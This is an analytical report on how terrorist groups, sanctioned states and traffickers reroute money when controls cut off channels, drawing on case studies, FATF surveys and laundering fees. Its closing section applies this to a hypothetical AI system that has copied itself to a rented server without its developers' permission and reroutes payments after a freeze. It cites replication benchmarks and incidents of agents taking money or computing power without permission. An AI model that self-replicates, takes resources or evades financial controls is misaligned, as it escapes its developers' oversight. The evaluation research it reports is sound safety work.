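Most of what outsiders know about the money of terrorist groups and sanctioned states comes from case reports, which investigators piece together from seized records, informants and prisoners. Researchers can pose as shoppers or as consultants who need a company, but they can't safely pose as donors to al-Qaeda. Case reports can show that a group used a certain route, but not how much money its supporters never sent, because there are no records of payments that weren't made.

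### Al-Qaeda's channels before and after 2001

*Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, gives a detailed account of al-Qaeda's finances. The three were on the staff of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they saw classified intelligence. Much of it came from captured al-Qaeda members, who may have lied or known only about the period before their arrest.

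Before the September 11 attacks, al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year. A small group of fund-raisers collected nearly all of this money from donors, mosques and charities, mainly in the Gulf. Many people believed that Osama bin Laden paid for the group from an inherited fortune, but he did not. Al-Qaeda gave between $10 million and $20 million a year to the Taliban, who sheltered it in Afghanistan.

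Al-Qaeda switched to moving much of its money through about a dozen trusted hawala brokers. Afghan banks were unreliable when bin Laden arrived in 1996, and governments watched banks elsewhere more closely after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998. In October 1999 the UN Security Council threatened to freeze the Taliban's assets unless they gave up bin Laden within 30 days. Al-Qaeda's operatives used that time to move money from British and German banks to Afghanistan.

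Al-Qaeda members abroad continued to use banks. About $300,000 passed through the American accounts of the 19 September 11 hijackers, who received wire transfers, deposited cash and traveller's cheques, and used cards on foreign accounts. Bank controls at the time were designed to detect drug money and large frauds, and could not pick out such ordinary transactions.

After the attacks, governments froze more than $136 million worldwide, including $36 million in the United States. The worldwide total is a poor measure of al-Qaeda's losses. It exceeds four years of the group's former spending, but Roth and colleagues found that al-Qaeda spent money about as fast as it came in and kept no central reserve, so much of the frozen money probably belonged to others, such as charities and transfer firms with suspected links to terrorists. American authorities later returned most of the money they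 had frozen from one such firm, a Somali remittance network.

The freezes also slowed quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Financing* cites reports that less than 20% of a $121 million total was frozen after mid-January 2002, so governments had frozen at least $97 million in roughly the first four months. Al-Qaeda may have moved the rest of its money out of reach, or there may have been little more to find. Roth and colleagues say people got around the freezes using simple methods, often within weeks. Later rules made this easier by requiring a waiting period before a freeze.

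Some writers thought al-Qaeda would fall back on hawala. Basile (2004), in *Going to the Source*, argued that hawala and poorly regulated Islamic banks gave the group a financial system it could always rely on. The Congressional Research Service mentions observers who thought it was also turning to gold and diamonds. The commission's staff, who had better access to intelligence, found no good evidence that al-Qaeda had funded itself through diamonds and concluded that its old hawala network had been largely destroyed. Several of the main brokers were in custody, and seized records had exposed others. Al-Qaeda probably found some new brokers, but couriers or senior operatives now carried large sums themselves. The group had therefore lost much of its fallback as well as its access to banks.

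### What the switch to couriers cost

A courier has to travel, and somebody has to arrange the time and place of the handover. Al-Qaeda usually chose couriers from among its own members, so it couldn't simply hire more when it needed them. According to Roth and colleagues, the shortage of trusted couriers caused significant delays, especially for operatives in remote places.

The leaders also lost control over spending. Before 2001 al-Qaeda had a finance committee, and its accountant was notoriously strict. He reportedly refused $1,500 for a trip to collect visas for the September 11 attacks, until bin Laden overruled him. By 2004 the committee had probably ceased to exist, and funding depended on personal connections. The war in Afghanistan scattered the leadership and probably contributed more to this change than any financial control.

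The staff give no figure for theft. *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (Limodio, 2022) draws on work by Shapiro and Siegel, who argue that a rich organisation may keep its local operatives short of money because it can't easily check what they do with it. Checking is harder still when the money moves as cash. If a courier is supposed to carry $100,000 from Dubai and delivers $80,000, no bank statement shows whether he stole the difference, paid it in bribes or never received it.

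By 2004 intelligence analysts thought that al-Qaeda's budget might be only a few million dollars a year. It also needed less money, since it no longer paid the Taliban. Without those payments, its earlier budget would have been $10 million to $20 million a year. If it was spending $3 million a year by 2004, its other spending had fallen by 70% to 85%, partly because the training camps it had funded no longer existed.

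Much of the fall in al-Qaeda's income had little to do with channels. The authorities had captured or killed several important fund-raisers. After the group attacked Riyadh in May 2003, Saudi donors grew more cautious, and the Saudi government began to watch them more closely. If a donor in Jeddah decides to keep his $10,000, that money does not move to couriers or any other channel. A case report that records only the switch to couriers would miss this money and overstate the share displaced.

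### What a smaller budget can prevent

The embassy bombings of 1998 cost about $10,000, the Bali bombings of 2002 about $20,000, and the September 11 attacks between $400,000 and $500,000. A control that stopped nine-tenths of al-Qaeda's money might therefore seem to achieve nothing, because the remaining $3 million a year could still have paid for 150 attacks that each cost as much as the Bali bombings.

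However, these figures leave out recruitment and training camps, on which al-Qaeda spent far more than it did on the attacks. US Treasury officials therefore argued that the freezes were worthwhile because they kept al-Qaeda from raising enough money to build another refuge like the one in Afghanistan or acquire a weapon of mass destruction. Roth and colleagues accepted that controls could limit large attacks, but thought that following the money had been more useful than blocking it because it led investigators to people and plots. Blocking money can also make it harder to follow, since a group that stops using banks no longer leaves bank records.

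Roth and colleagues knew of no attack that a shortage of cash had interrupted. This is limited evidence, since intelligence files would rarely record an attack that a cell never planned because it had no money. Testing whether a lack of money prevents attacks requires comparing places where funding changed with places where it did not.

### Charitable giving and attacks in Pakistan

Limodio did this using Pakistan's law on zakat, the share of their wealth that Muslims must give to charity each year. The government collects some of it by taking 2.5% of bank deposits at the start of Ramadan, but only from Sunni Muslims whose deposits exceed the value of about 612 grams of silver. It announces the threshold a couple of days beforehand.

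Suppose a Sunni shopkeeper has $250 in the bank. When silver costs $9 an ounce, the threshold is about $177 and he pays $6.25. At $16.10 an ounce, the threshold rises to about $317, so he pays nothing and can give more to a charity he chooses. Most charities are harmless, but several Pakistani terrorist groups have had legal charitable branches. A rise in the world price of silver can therefore increase terrorist funding in Sunni areas for reasons unrelated to local politics or policing.

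Survey data support the first step. When silver rose from $9 to $16.10, average donations by middle-income people in Sunni-majority areas rose 11%, from about $46 to $52. Donations elsewhere did not respond.

Limodio then followed 1,750 cities from 1970 to 2018, a period with more than 14,000 attacks. In an average month, a city had a 0.75% chance of an attack. In the month Ramadan began and the following month, the same rise in silver prices added 0.48 percentage points to this chance in Sunni-majority cities, relative to other cities. Sunni groups carried out most of the extra attacks. The increase did not appear around another Muslim festival when people also give to charity but their giving does not depend on silver.

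The attacks came where and when the donations did, which suggests that local terrorist cells were short of money and could not easily get it from elsewhere. If the groups could store and move money freely, a windfall in Lahore during Ramadan might just as well pay for an attack in Karachi six months later. Attacks did not fall below their usual level in the following months, so the groups were not merely bringing forward attacks they had already planned. These findings imply that a cell that loses local donations can't always replace them, and that some attacks will then not happen.

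The study measures donations and attacks, but not how much of the donated money reached the attackers. An 11% rise in giving by one income group coincided with a rise in attacks equal to almost two-thirds of the average rate. For the donations to explain this, extremist charities must have received an unusually large share of the extra money, or attacks must be very sensitive to small sums. A high silver price also leaves the government with less zakat to spend on the poor, which could cause resentment in Sunni cities and so lead to attacks. Limodio's finding that Sunni groups were responsible for most of the increase makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because resentful Sunnis might join or help Sunni groups.

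Limodio also reports that only expensive attacks responded clearly to funding. The chance of a bombing or armed assault rose by 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.07 points for cheaper attacks such as kidnappings. The gap is smaller in relative terms because cheaper attacks were rare to begin with. Expensive attacks rose by about 60% from their usual frequency and cheaper ones by about 40%, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

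The effect on attacks was three to six times the average in areas where an unusually large share of charities dealt in cash. Limodio's explanation is that cheques and bank transfers are more likely than cash to expose a charity that passes money to terrorists. If so, getting charities to use banks instead of cash could reduce attacks even if donors gave as much as before.

These findings may be consistent with al-Qaeda's case, because the groups had different access to money. Al-Qaeda before 2001 was an international organisation with rich donors and could send $20,000 almost anywhere, while a local cell in Pakistan may have had nobody to ask for funds.

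### Hamas and its appeal for bitcoin

In January 2019 the al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of the Palestinian group Hamas, publicly asked supporters for bitcoin. The Brigades later used their websites to create a new address for each donor and promised that nobody could trace the payments, but American agents did. In August 2020 the US Justice Department announced that it had moved against 150 cryptocurrency accounts connected with the campaign. Agents had also taken over one of the Brigades' websites and run it in secret, as the Dutch police did with Hansa, so donations intended for Hamas went to the US government.

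Israel ordered the seizure of more cryptocurrency in 2021. Reuters reported that in April 2023 the Brigades told supporters to stop sending bitcoin, citing concern for donors' safety and growing efforts against them. Users of a channel rarely say publicly why they are giving it up. The announcement is good evidence that tracing had made bitcoin less attractive, but it does not show how much donors would otherwise have sent.

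Hamas had older channels for receiving money. In January 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on money changers in Gaza who it said had helped transfer tens of millions of dollars from Iran. But these dealers were in business before Hamas's armed wing, the Qassam Brigades, stopped taking bitcoin donations, so their transfers can't be counted as displaced donations. While a state that sends millions can arrange a broker at both ends, a supporter abroad who wants to give $50 may not know any broker, and may give to a charity instead or keep the money.

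Hamas's supporters did not abandon cryptocurrency completely either. In March 2025 the Justice Department seized about $200,000 from addresses that it linked to Hamas. Organisers had been giving donors a changing list of addresses in an encrypted chat group, and more than $1.5 million had passed through the scheme since October 2024. The Brigades had stopped asking the general public for bitcoin, but people in private groups could still give. Using private groups protected donors better but presumably reached fewer of them.

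### Iran's exchange houses and foreign companies

In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network carries payment instructions between almost all the world's banks, disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had sanctioned. It reconnected many of them in 2016, after the nuclear agreement, and suspended several again in November 2018, when American sanctions returned. Because SWIFT carries messages rather than money, Iranian banks could in principle still send instructions another way, but most foreign banks would not act on them because they risked American penalties.

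Iranian traders came to rely on exchange houses, which work much like hawala brokers but on the scale of a bank. Suppose a refinery in China owes an Iranian oil seller $10 million. The refinery pays a company in Hong Kong that has no visible connection with Iran. An exchange house in Tehran controls the company and credits the seller in its own books. When an Iranian importer needs $2 million to pay for wheat, the exchange house has another of its companies, perhaps in Dubai, pay the supplier, and takes the equivalent in rials from the importer. Both foreign payments look like ordinary trade between companies outside Iran.

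In October 2025 the US Treasury's FinCEN reported that American financial institutions had identified about $9 billion of possible activity by Iran-linked networks in 2024. Foreign shell companies accounted for roughly $5 billion. The report shows that money linked to Iran was still passing through American banks despite sanctions meant to keep it out.

The $9 billion total does not measure how much money Iran moved overall. Payments in Chinese or Emirati currency may never pass through an American bank, and some of the total may be lawful trade that only looked suspicious. As with the reports on Chinese networks, the total may also count the same money more than once.

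There is also no comparable figure for the years before 2012. Governments restricted purchases of Iranian oil at about the same time as they restricted payments, so a sale that never took place may have failed because it lacked a buyer, a ship or a bank. These records are therefore not enough to calculate a displacement share for the loss of SWIFT.

The case of Babak Zanjani, an Iranian businessman, gives some idea of what switching from state banks to a private middleman could cost a government. He sold oil and moved the proceeds for the Iranian government when its own banks could not. In 2016 an Iranian court sentenced him to death for keeping about $2.7 billion, a sentence later commuted. Zanjani said he was willing to pay but sanctions prevented him from transferring the money. Either way, the government went without the money because it had to rely on him. One case is weak evidence of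 the usual rate of loss, however, since smaller thefts would rarely reach the newspapers.

Cryptocurrency has given Iran another way to be paid. In September 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned two Iranians who, it said, had arranged the purchase of more than $100 million in cryptocurrency for the government's oil sales since 2023. Elliptic, a cryptocurrency tracing company, reported in January 2026 that Iran's central bank had acquired at least $507 million in the stablecoin USDT. These amounts are small beside $9 billion a year, but they cover only the addresses that investigators identified. Tether, which issues USDT, could also freeze Iran's holdings. Russian users avoided that risk by adopting A7A5, a rouble token with a friendlier issuer.

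### What governments tell FATF

Individual cases are weak evidence of whether terrorists and launderers in general are changing channels. FATF tries to find out by collecting cases and opinions from its members. France and a UN counter-terrorism body led the work on its 2025 terrorist financing report, which drew on contributions from across FATF's network of countries.

The report describes groups adding new channels more than replacing old ones. Cash and hawala "remain widely used" while online payment services and mobile money are growing more popular, according to Kashmir Life's *Global Financial Watchdog Exposes Jaish’s E-commerce Procurement for 2019 Pulwama Attack*, which quotes the report at length. CIMA, the Cayman Islands' financial regulator, adds in its summary, *New FATF Insights on Terrorist Financing*, that groups combine couriers and hawala with crowdfunding and cryptocurrency.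 They also depend more on regional hubs and on self-funded cells, and a cell that lives on wages or petty crime receives no transfer from abroad that a bank could block.

None of this shows that controls caused the changes. Mobile money has become more popular among the general public in many countries, and terrorists would probably have adopted it even without bank checks on customers. FATF (2026) links the changes to technology, noting after its June meeting that terrorists' financing methods vary with their access to new platforms.

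FATF's September 2026 report on underground banking and hawala draws on evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions. Nearly 90% of the jurisdictions that answered its survey said such systems operated in their territory, according to Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes 'money laundering as a service'*. FATF also mentions schemes that laundered more than €500 million within a few months.

Such survey results probably overstate how common the problem is worldwide. Most of the more than 190 jurisdictions that FATF and its regional partners assessed in their last round did not contribute, and those with large hawala networks had more reason to do so. A country where police had just broken up a large network might also rank hawala higher than one where police had never looked for one.

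FATF writes of the "growing role" of these systems, but growth is hard to establish from a single survey of officials, who see only the cases that reach them. FATF could at least distinguish a change in crime from a change in who replied if it put the same questions to the same countries every few years and asked how many cases and how much money each answer was based on.

Nearly 70% of respondents reported that hawala brokers were adopting new technology. Customers can now start a transfer from a bank account or phone, and some brokers settle debts with each other in stablecoins. Yasmeen in New York, for instance, could send Ghulam $5,000 in USDT instead of underbilling him for telephone equipment. A researcher watching the blockchain might then conclude that $5,000 had moved from trade-based laundering to cryptocurrency. But the taxi driver would still have handed his cash to Yasmeen, and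 his brother would still have received rupees in Karachi.

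## Prices, surveys and the channels that are hardest to replace

FATF's surveys record what officials believe launderers are doing, while launderers' fees come closer to measuring what controls cost criminals. If banks turn traffickers away and the traffickers switch to couriers, demand for couriers will rise and they should be able to charge more. A trafficker who paid 5% before a crackdown and pays 12% afterwards has a substitution cost of 7 cents on the dollar.

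Fees are easier to interpret alongside a measure of volume. If a courier's fee and his business both grow after a crackdown on banks, money has probably moved to him. If his fee rises but his business shrinks, customs officers may have made his work riskier. A fee can also fall because customers have left, as probably happened to New York's money transmitters in 1996. An unchanged fee may mean that few people switched, or that the alternative channel had enough capacity for those who did. Fees are therefore a better test of whether displacement hurts the people moving money than of how much money moved.

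### What launderers charge

Investigators seldom record fees, because prosecutors don't need them to win a conviction. In their research review *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter (2006) add that a "price" can mean either what the launderer earns or what the client loses. A shopkeeper might charge a dealer 5% to mix drug money with his takings, but the invented sales also incur sales tax, perhaps another 5%. The launderer then earns 5% while the dealer loses 10%, and the dealer's loss is what matters for judging a control.

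Sometimes most of the money lost in laundering doesn't go to anyone in the laundering business. A man called Ray laundered drug money for a criminal organisation by buying cars and reselling them for cheques that he could bank. He bought one sports car for about $55,000, borrowing $40,000 and paying the rest in cash. He had taken out several such loans and often repaid them early with more cash. Much of the cost came from the cars losing value.

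The table combines fees from this review with later figures from *Cash and carry* (Soudijn and Reuter, 2016), *The Money Exchange Dealers of Kabul* (Maimbo, 2003) and an American indictment quoted by Paul, Weiss.

| Service | Date | Fee | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering for an American drug operation | Late 1980s | 4.5%, or 5% if fast | Agents posed as launderers |
| Cash from Europe to Colombia | 1998 | 13–14% | Insider's statement to Dutch police |
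| Laundering in general | By 2002 | 4–8%, sometimes 12% | Study cited by the US Treasury |
| Hawala to and within Afghanistan | 2002–03 | 1–2% | Interviews with dealers and customers |
| Cash from the Netherlands to South America | 2003–11 | 10–17% | Seized accounts, partly estimated |
| Laundering for drug dealers | By 2006 | 7–15% | Investigators' general impression |
| Laundering for a South American cocaine operation | By 2013 | 5–10% | Undercover agent's affidavit |
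| Chinese networks in the United States | By 2025 | 0.5–2% | Prosecutors' allegation |

The figure of up to 8% that Colella and colleagues cite comes from a 2004 book by Reuter and Edwin Truman, and it matches the top of the usual range in the Treasury's study. These figures don't form a proper series, because some fees cover only moving the cash while others include getting it into a bank. The agents who charged 4.5% in the 1980s may also have set a low price to attract customers, and Levi and Reuter mention much higher margins later in the same operation.

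Only the two fees for smuggling cash to Colombia are for roughly the same service at different times. Soudijn and Reuter suggest that the fee may have risen from 13–14% in 1998 to 17% by 2008 as controls tightened. But 17% is the highest fee in their records and may also cover getting the money into a bank. Their general range of 10–15% includes the 1998 fee, so the evidence for an increase is weak.

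### The accounts of the cash smugglers

The Dutch figures deserve more weight than the others because the smugglers wrote them down for their own use. In six investigations, police seized notebooks and spreadsheets from coordinators who sent cash to South America for cocaine traffickers. Over the 45 months the records cover, the coordinators took in about €317 million and sent out at least €277 million. A typical courier carried about €300,000, hidden in a suitcase lining or a false bottom.

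Changing small notes into €500 notes cost about 3%. The courier received an average of €6,000, or 2% of a typical load, and the air ticket cost another 0.4–0.8%. With smaller expenses included, the recorded costs totalled 4–9%. The rest of the 10–17% is the researchers' estimate of the coordinator's pay, the broker's profit and the cost of seizures. A few contract prices of 14–17%, recorded in one set of accounts, support this estimate.

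The broker in South America had to compensate the trafficker for cash that officers seized. In one two-week period, officers caught two of nine couriers and seized the 22% of the money they were carrying. Another operation lost about 15%. A broker charging 17% could not cover such losses and his other costs for long, so these were probably unusually bad periods, perhaps because the police were already watching.

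Dutch banks told the researchers that they would charge a business customer 0.1% to send money to Colombia. The Moneyness blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) calls the extra cost of using other routes an "AML tax" on crime, and counts this cost as a success even when officers seize nothing. One reader objected that traffickers pay most of this money to other criminals. Each trafficker is still poorer, but criminals as a group lose only what officers seize and what they pay to non-criminals, such as airlines. Levi and Reuter similarly prefer controls that push offenders towards methods where more of the cost is tax and less is a launderer's income.

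Controls may not be the only reason for the high fee. Soudijn and Reuter think it may also reflect how little lawful trade there was between the Netherlands and Colombia. Dutch exports to Colombia were only €461 million in 2013, which left little room to hide drug money in false invoices, and Colombia probably had no large hawala network. They also suggest that criminals may be bad at finding cheaper methods. They propose comparing the Dutch fee with fees in countries that enforce their rules less strictly. Spain would be a good place to study the effect of trade, because it trades far more with Colombia.

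The researchers estimate that even this expensive method of moving the money added less than 2.5% to the street price of cocaine, though it added about 17% to the wholesale price. This supports the assumption of Colella and colleagues that more expensive laundering does not much reduce drug sales.

The withdrawal of the €500 note offers a further test. In 2016 the European Central Bank decided to phase it out by the end of 2018. A courier who carries 600 notes can take €300,000 in €500 notes but only €120,000 in €200 notes. If his pay and ticket come to €7,800, the switch to €200 notes raises them from 2.6% of the load to 6.5%. However, one smuggler paid 3% to obtain €500 notes and 1% to obtain €200 notes. With those fees included, the total cost would rise only from 5.6% to 7.5%, plus any losses from extra seizures. Financial records seized since 2018 could show whether brokers raised their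 fees by about this much or stopped using couriers.

### Why Chinese networks charge so little

According to the indictment, the Chinese networks charge 0.5–2%, whereas older launderers charged 5–10% or more. If a cartel can move its cash for 1%, three decades of controls have apparently added almost nothing to its costs.

FinCEN (2025) gives a different explanation, that the networks earn most of their revenue by selling the dollars to Chinese customers at a high rate. Suppose a broker spends 4% of the money on collecting cash, paying people to deposit it and covering losses. If his Chinese buyers pay 6% above the official rate, he could charge the cartel nothing and still make 2%. Without those buyers, he would have to charge the cartel more than 4% to make a profit. On this view, American controls do make laundering expensive, but Chinese savers cover the expense through the rate they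 pay for dollars.

This explanation is only a partial defence of the controls. The cartel still pays very little, so it has no more reason to give up a drug deal than if laundering were cheap for everyone. The network also takes on the risk of seizure, so the cartel gets more for its fee than laundering alone. The explanation does mean that a new control could raise the broker's costs without changing the cartel's fee, as long as the buyers were willing to pay more.

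Fees from different years could help test whether demand from Chinese buyers sets the price. If it does, cartels' fees should have fallen after China introduced strict capital controls in 2016, and should rise again if China relaxes them. Researchers would need the broker's exchange rate as well as the stated fee. A broker who charges 1% but pays 17.5 pesos to the dollar when the market rate is 18 takes almost 4% in total.

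Global Financial Integrity (2020), a research group that interviewed experts on the United States, Mexico and Colombia, names cash smuggling and trade-based laundering as the two main ways of moving drug money between countries. If every trafficker could use a Chinese broker for 1%, few would pay 10% for a courier on the same route. Some presumably don't know such a broker or don't trust one. Part of the gap in fees may also come from different routes and dates, since the Dutch accounts are much older than the indictment.

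High costs also give criminals a reason to look for new methods. According to Policing Insight, cryptocurrency became important in the cocaine trade through cash smuggling. That would make sense if cryptocurrency brokers charge much less than 10%, but reliable figures for their fees are scarce.

### When lawful senders lose their banks

Controls also harm lawful customers. In 2013 Barclays told more than 140 British remittance companies that it would close their accounts. *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* (Lowery and Ramachandran, 2015), a report for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes similar closures in the United States and Australia. Larger companies kept their accounts. Industry bodies said that many smaller ones had closed, become agents of bigger firms or disguised their business to keep a bank account.

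These industry bodies had an interest in stressing the damage, and the report acknowledged that the data were too weak for general conclusions. It urged the World Bank to publish the results of its own survey of banks, remittance firms and governments and, if possible, the underlying answers. A survey of firms would still miss those that had already closed, and firms that had disguised their business would have good reason not to admit it.

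Somalia shows why the type of closure matters. In November 2001 the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, then Somalia's largest remittance company, on suspicion of links to al-Qaeda. Prosecutors never charged the company with financing terrorism. Somalia had no functioning banking system, and many families relied on money from relatives abroad. Rival companies such as Dahabshiil took over much of al-Barakaat's business.

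In 2013 Barclays planned to close the accounts of several remittance companies, including Dahabshiil, but a court ordered it to keep Dahabshiil's account open for a time. The 2001 freeze had removed one company, and its rivals could still serve its customers. The Barclays closures would have taken away bank accounts that many of the companies needed, and few other large banks wanted their business.

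A remittance company without a bank account can still take cash from a Somali nurse in London, but it has to get the money abroad some other way. Lowery and Ramachandran report that firms unable to send funds electronically turned to less transparent methods, including exchanges of bulk cash. The nurse may notice no difference, because she still hands her money to the same shop. But a customs officer who finds £300,000 in a suitcase can no longer assume it came from crime, because it might be the wages of several hundred nurses and cleaners.

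Suppose hawala brokers in a city handle £10 million a month, of which £1 million is illicit. If remittance firms lose their bank accounts and £20 million a month in wages moves to the brokers, the illicit share falls from 10% to 3.3%. Assuming all transfers are the same size, an inspector who checks 300 at random would find about ten illicit ones, down from about 30. The amount of illicit money has not changed, but each illicit transfer is less likely to be found.

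The additional wages also make it cheaper to send illicit money the other way, since brokers can settle by matching payments in opposite directions. When more wages go from London to Mogadishu, a corrupt official in Mogadishu can have more money paid out in London.

Hawala brokers usually don't separate legal from illicit money. A Somali broker told the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), "We don't ask questions," according to its paper of the same name. In Afghanistan, a trafficker's transfer of $500,000 would not have stood out, because aid agencies had no working banks to use and routinely sent large sums through hawala. Maimbo reports that non-governmental organisations alone had sent at least $200 million this way since the fall of the Taliban, and that single transfers above $500,000 were not unusual.

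ENACT (2025), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, writes that people use hawala mainly where access to formal banking is restricted. CGAP, an organisation that promotes access to financial services, attributes the surge in Afghan demand for hawala since 2021 to economic crisis, migration and distrust of banks. Growth in hawala after a crackdown on banks is therefore poor evidence that criminals have switched to it, since the new customers may be mostly people whom banks stopped serving.

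### The channels compared

In the table, † marks entries based on records, observed transactions or interviews with several providers or users. Unmarked entries are based on single reports, prosecutors' claims or reasoning about how the channel works. Chinese networks have their own row because their fee depends heavily on the buyers of dollars.

| Channel | Fee | Speed | Limit on volume | Personal trust | Traceability | Need for a regulated firm |
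|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | 0.1% for a lawful business† | Hours to days | Whatever the bank will accept | Little | High† | Always† |
| Cash courier | Costs of 4–9%†; 10–17% in all | Days | About €300,000 a trip† | High | Low | Often, to change notes† |
| Hawala | 1–2% in Afghanistan† | 6–12 hours to Kabul† | Over $500,000 at once in Kabul† | High | Low without brokers' books | Sometimes, to settle |
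| Chinese network | 0.5–2% | Almost instant | Demand for dollars | High | Low, except for deposits | Usually, to bank the cash |
| Trade | Unknown | Weeks | Lawful trade on the route | At both ends | Medium, through customs records | Usually |
| Front company | Tax and running costs | Months to set up | Believable takings | Some | High, but looks lawful | To bank the takings |
| Cryptocurrency | Unknown for brokers | Minutes† | Ability to cash out | Little to send, more to cash out | Payments public†, owners often hidden | For most stablecoins† and often to cash out |

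Even the well-supported entries may not apply elsewhere. Newspapers report higher hawala fees than Maimbo found in Afghanistan. Dawn, for example, mentions around 5%, with payment in a day or two. The evidence on fees is weakest for trade and cryptocurrency, two of the main alternatives when banks tighten their checks.

### Small users and large ones

Many criminals could easily do without every channel in the table. Levi and Soudijn (2020), in *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money*, note that many offenders spend their cash on nightclubs, casinos and other pleasures. Others use it to pay accomplices or buy the next shipment of drugs, so it never needs to look lawful. Some use simple methods, such as having a relative pretend to lend them their own money. Police sometimes find hundreds of thousands or even millions of euros behind false walls and under floorboards. For a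 dealer who makes €50,000 a year, bank controls may change little except where he keeps his savings.

A large trafficking operation has fewer choices. The busiest of the Dutch coordinators took in about €11 million a month. At €300,000 a trip, he would have needed about 37 courier trips a month to move it. To pass it off as the takings of launderettes, each absorbing €100,000 a year, he would have needed more than 1,300 of them. He sent about €10 million a month abroad, and false invoices for that amount would have been hard to miss, because €120 million a year was equal to roughly a quarter of all Dutch exports to Colombia in 2013.

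A trafficker of this size may also need a specialist. Levi and Soudijn distinguish professional launderers from people who merely sign documents for a company or a property. Some signatories are addicts whom a launderer finds in a bar, pays a couple of hundred euros and can easily replace. A professional who can set up companies in several countries and won't steal the money is much harder to find. Arresting one could set a trafficker back more than closing several of his companies, though researchers know little about how many such professionals there are.

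### Cash-out, dollar clearing and large volumes

The evidence partly supports the common view that cash-out, dollar clearing and large volumes are the hardest obstacles to get past, but each obstacle matters to different people.

Someone who has stolen cryptocurrency wants ordinary money, while a drug dealer already has banknotes and wants something less bulky. Both need someone to make the exchange. The Dutch smugglers paid as much to change small notes into large ones as to have a courier fly the money across an ocean. They used a tobacconist, other middlemen and a corrupt bank employee who, with her colleagues, changed more than €23 million. The price they paid is good evidence that exchanging cash was difficult, but the case also shows how much one corrupt employee can do.

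People can sometimes avoid the exchange. A trafficker who pays his suppliers in cryptocurrency can leave that step to them, and one who hands banknotes to a Chinese network receives pesos in Mexico. The network or its customers still have to get the banknotes into American banks, often through students and other people who lend their accounts. Levi and Soudijn report that in Britain, Santander closes about 10,800 accounts a year on suspicion that the holders are moving criminal money. Closures like these force launderers to keep recruiting account holders, but don't show how many accounts the launderers still have.

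Dollar clearing matters more to states and banks than to a cartel that gets paid by swapping dollar notes for pesos. A dollar payment between two foreign banks usually passes through accounts at American banks, so the United States can block it. A sanctioned state can't easily replace this system for large purchases in its own name. But it may be able to pay in another currency or use the system in somebody else's name, as Iran did through foreign shell companies. Stablecoins let people hold and send dollars without a bank account, though the issuer can freeze them.

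The evidence conflicts on whether brokers charge more to move larger sums. Levi and Reuter expect fees to rise with the amount, because a larger sum is more likely to attract attention. But they also mention a Colombian peso broker who said he charged less for larger amounts, and Maimbo found that Afghan dealers' prices depended partly on volume. Both kinds of broker serve many lawful or semi-lawful customers. The peso broker sells to importers, and the Afghan dealer serves traders and charities.

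Volume therefore seems to be a problem mainly where illicit money has no larger flow to join or match. Each extra €300,000 sent by courier needs another suitcase, but a Chinese network can take more as long as it has buyers for the dollars. Controls can also make volume an obstacle. Mexico generally limits individuals to $4,000 in cash deposits a month, so a trafficker would need 250 accounts to bank $1 million in that time. But these limits also helped push traffickers to the Chinese networks, which avoid this obstacle.

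A small, honest remittance company may find a lost bank account harder to replace than a cartel does. Like the spam sellers who lost their card accounts, it needs a regulated firm that will keep serving it. It can't hide behind a shell company without breaking the law, and it can't pay 10% to move its customers' money because those customers can go to a larger competitor. A trafficker can use a shell company or pay the 10%, and a large one may have a Chinese broker who moves his money for 1%.

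## Whether an AI system cut off from money could reroute it

A trafficker who loses a bank account can hide behind a shell company or pay somebody else to take the risk. An AI system might be able to do the same. Suppose one has copied itself to a rented server without its developers' permission and pays the rent in a dollar stablecoin. The issuer then freezes its wallet, or the server company closes its account. What share of its lost payments could it make another way, such as from another wallet, to another company or through a person's bank account?

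Nobody has measured this displacement share. The evidence consists of tests of the separate skills an AI system would need, records of AI agents spending money with permission, and a few incidents in which agents took money or computing power without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet.

### How much money it would need

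Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse an AI system that pays for its own operation. It can keep running without a sponsor if

expected revenue ≥ cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts

Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, for one recent model. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a single week, which would just have covered that cost, but the $200 figure comes from a post by the agent's builder. In a test they cite, agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure dates from 2025 and is probably much too low for current agents.

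At $168 a week, one copy would be a small user, closer to the dentist with undeclared fees than to a cartel. Ten thousand copies would need about $7.3 million a month, approaching the €11 million a month that the busiest Dutch cash coordinator took in. Limits on volume would therefore matter little for a single copy but a great deal for a large population.

### Tests of obtaining money and accounts

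Marino and Juels (2025) report in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that evaluators were already testing in 2023 whether a model could set up a Bitcoin wallet. The fullest tests came in 2025 with *RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities: getting hold of the model's own files, obtaining money or computing, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running. The researchers wrote 20 groups of tasks and tested seven models on them in a closed environment, mostly with simulated banks, shops and cloud companies.

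The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when the researchers used the hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will score about 50%. This measure is reasonable for setting up a wallet, which can be retried without consequence, but too generous for opening a bank account, because a bank may notice the failed attempts.

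Models did well at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simple version of the identity check that banks use. The Institute concluded that models would face serious barriers in the ordinary financial system without human help. It expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because image generation had advanced since the tests.

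The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining computing and money and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. The 60% figure combines several abilities, so it doesn't show whether models had learned to pass the identity check.

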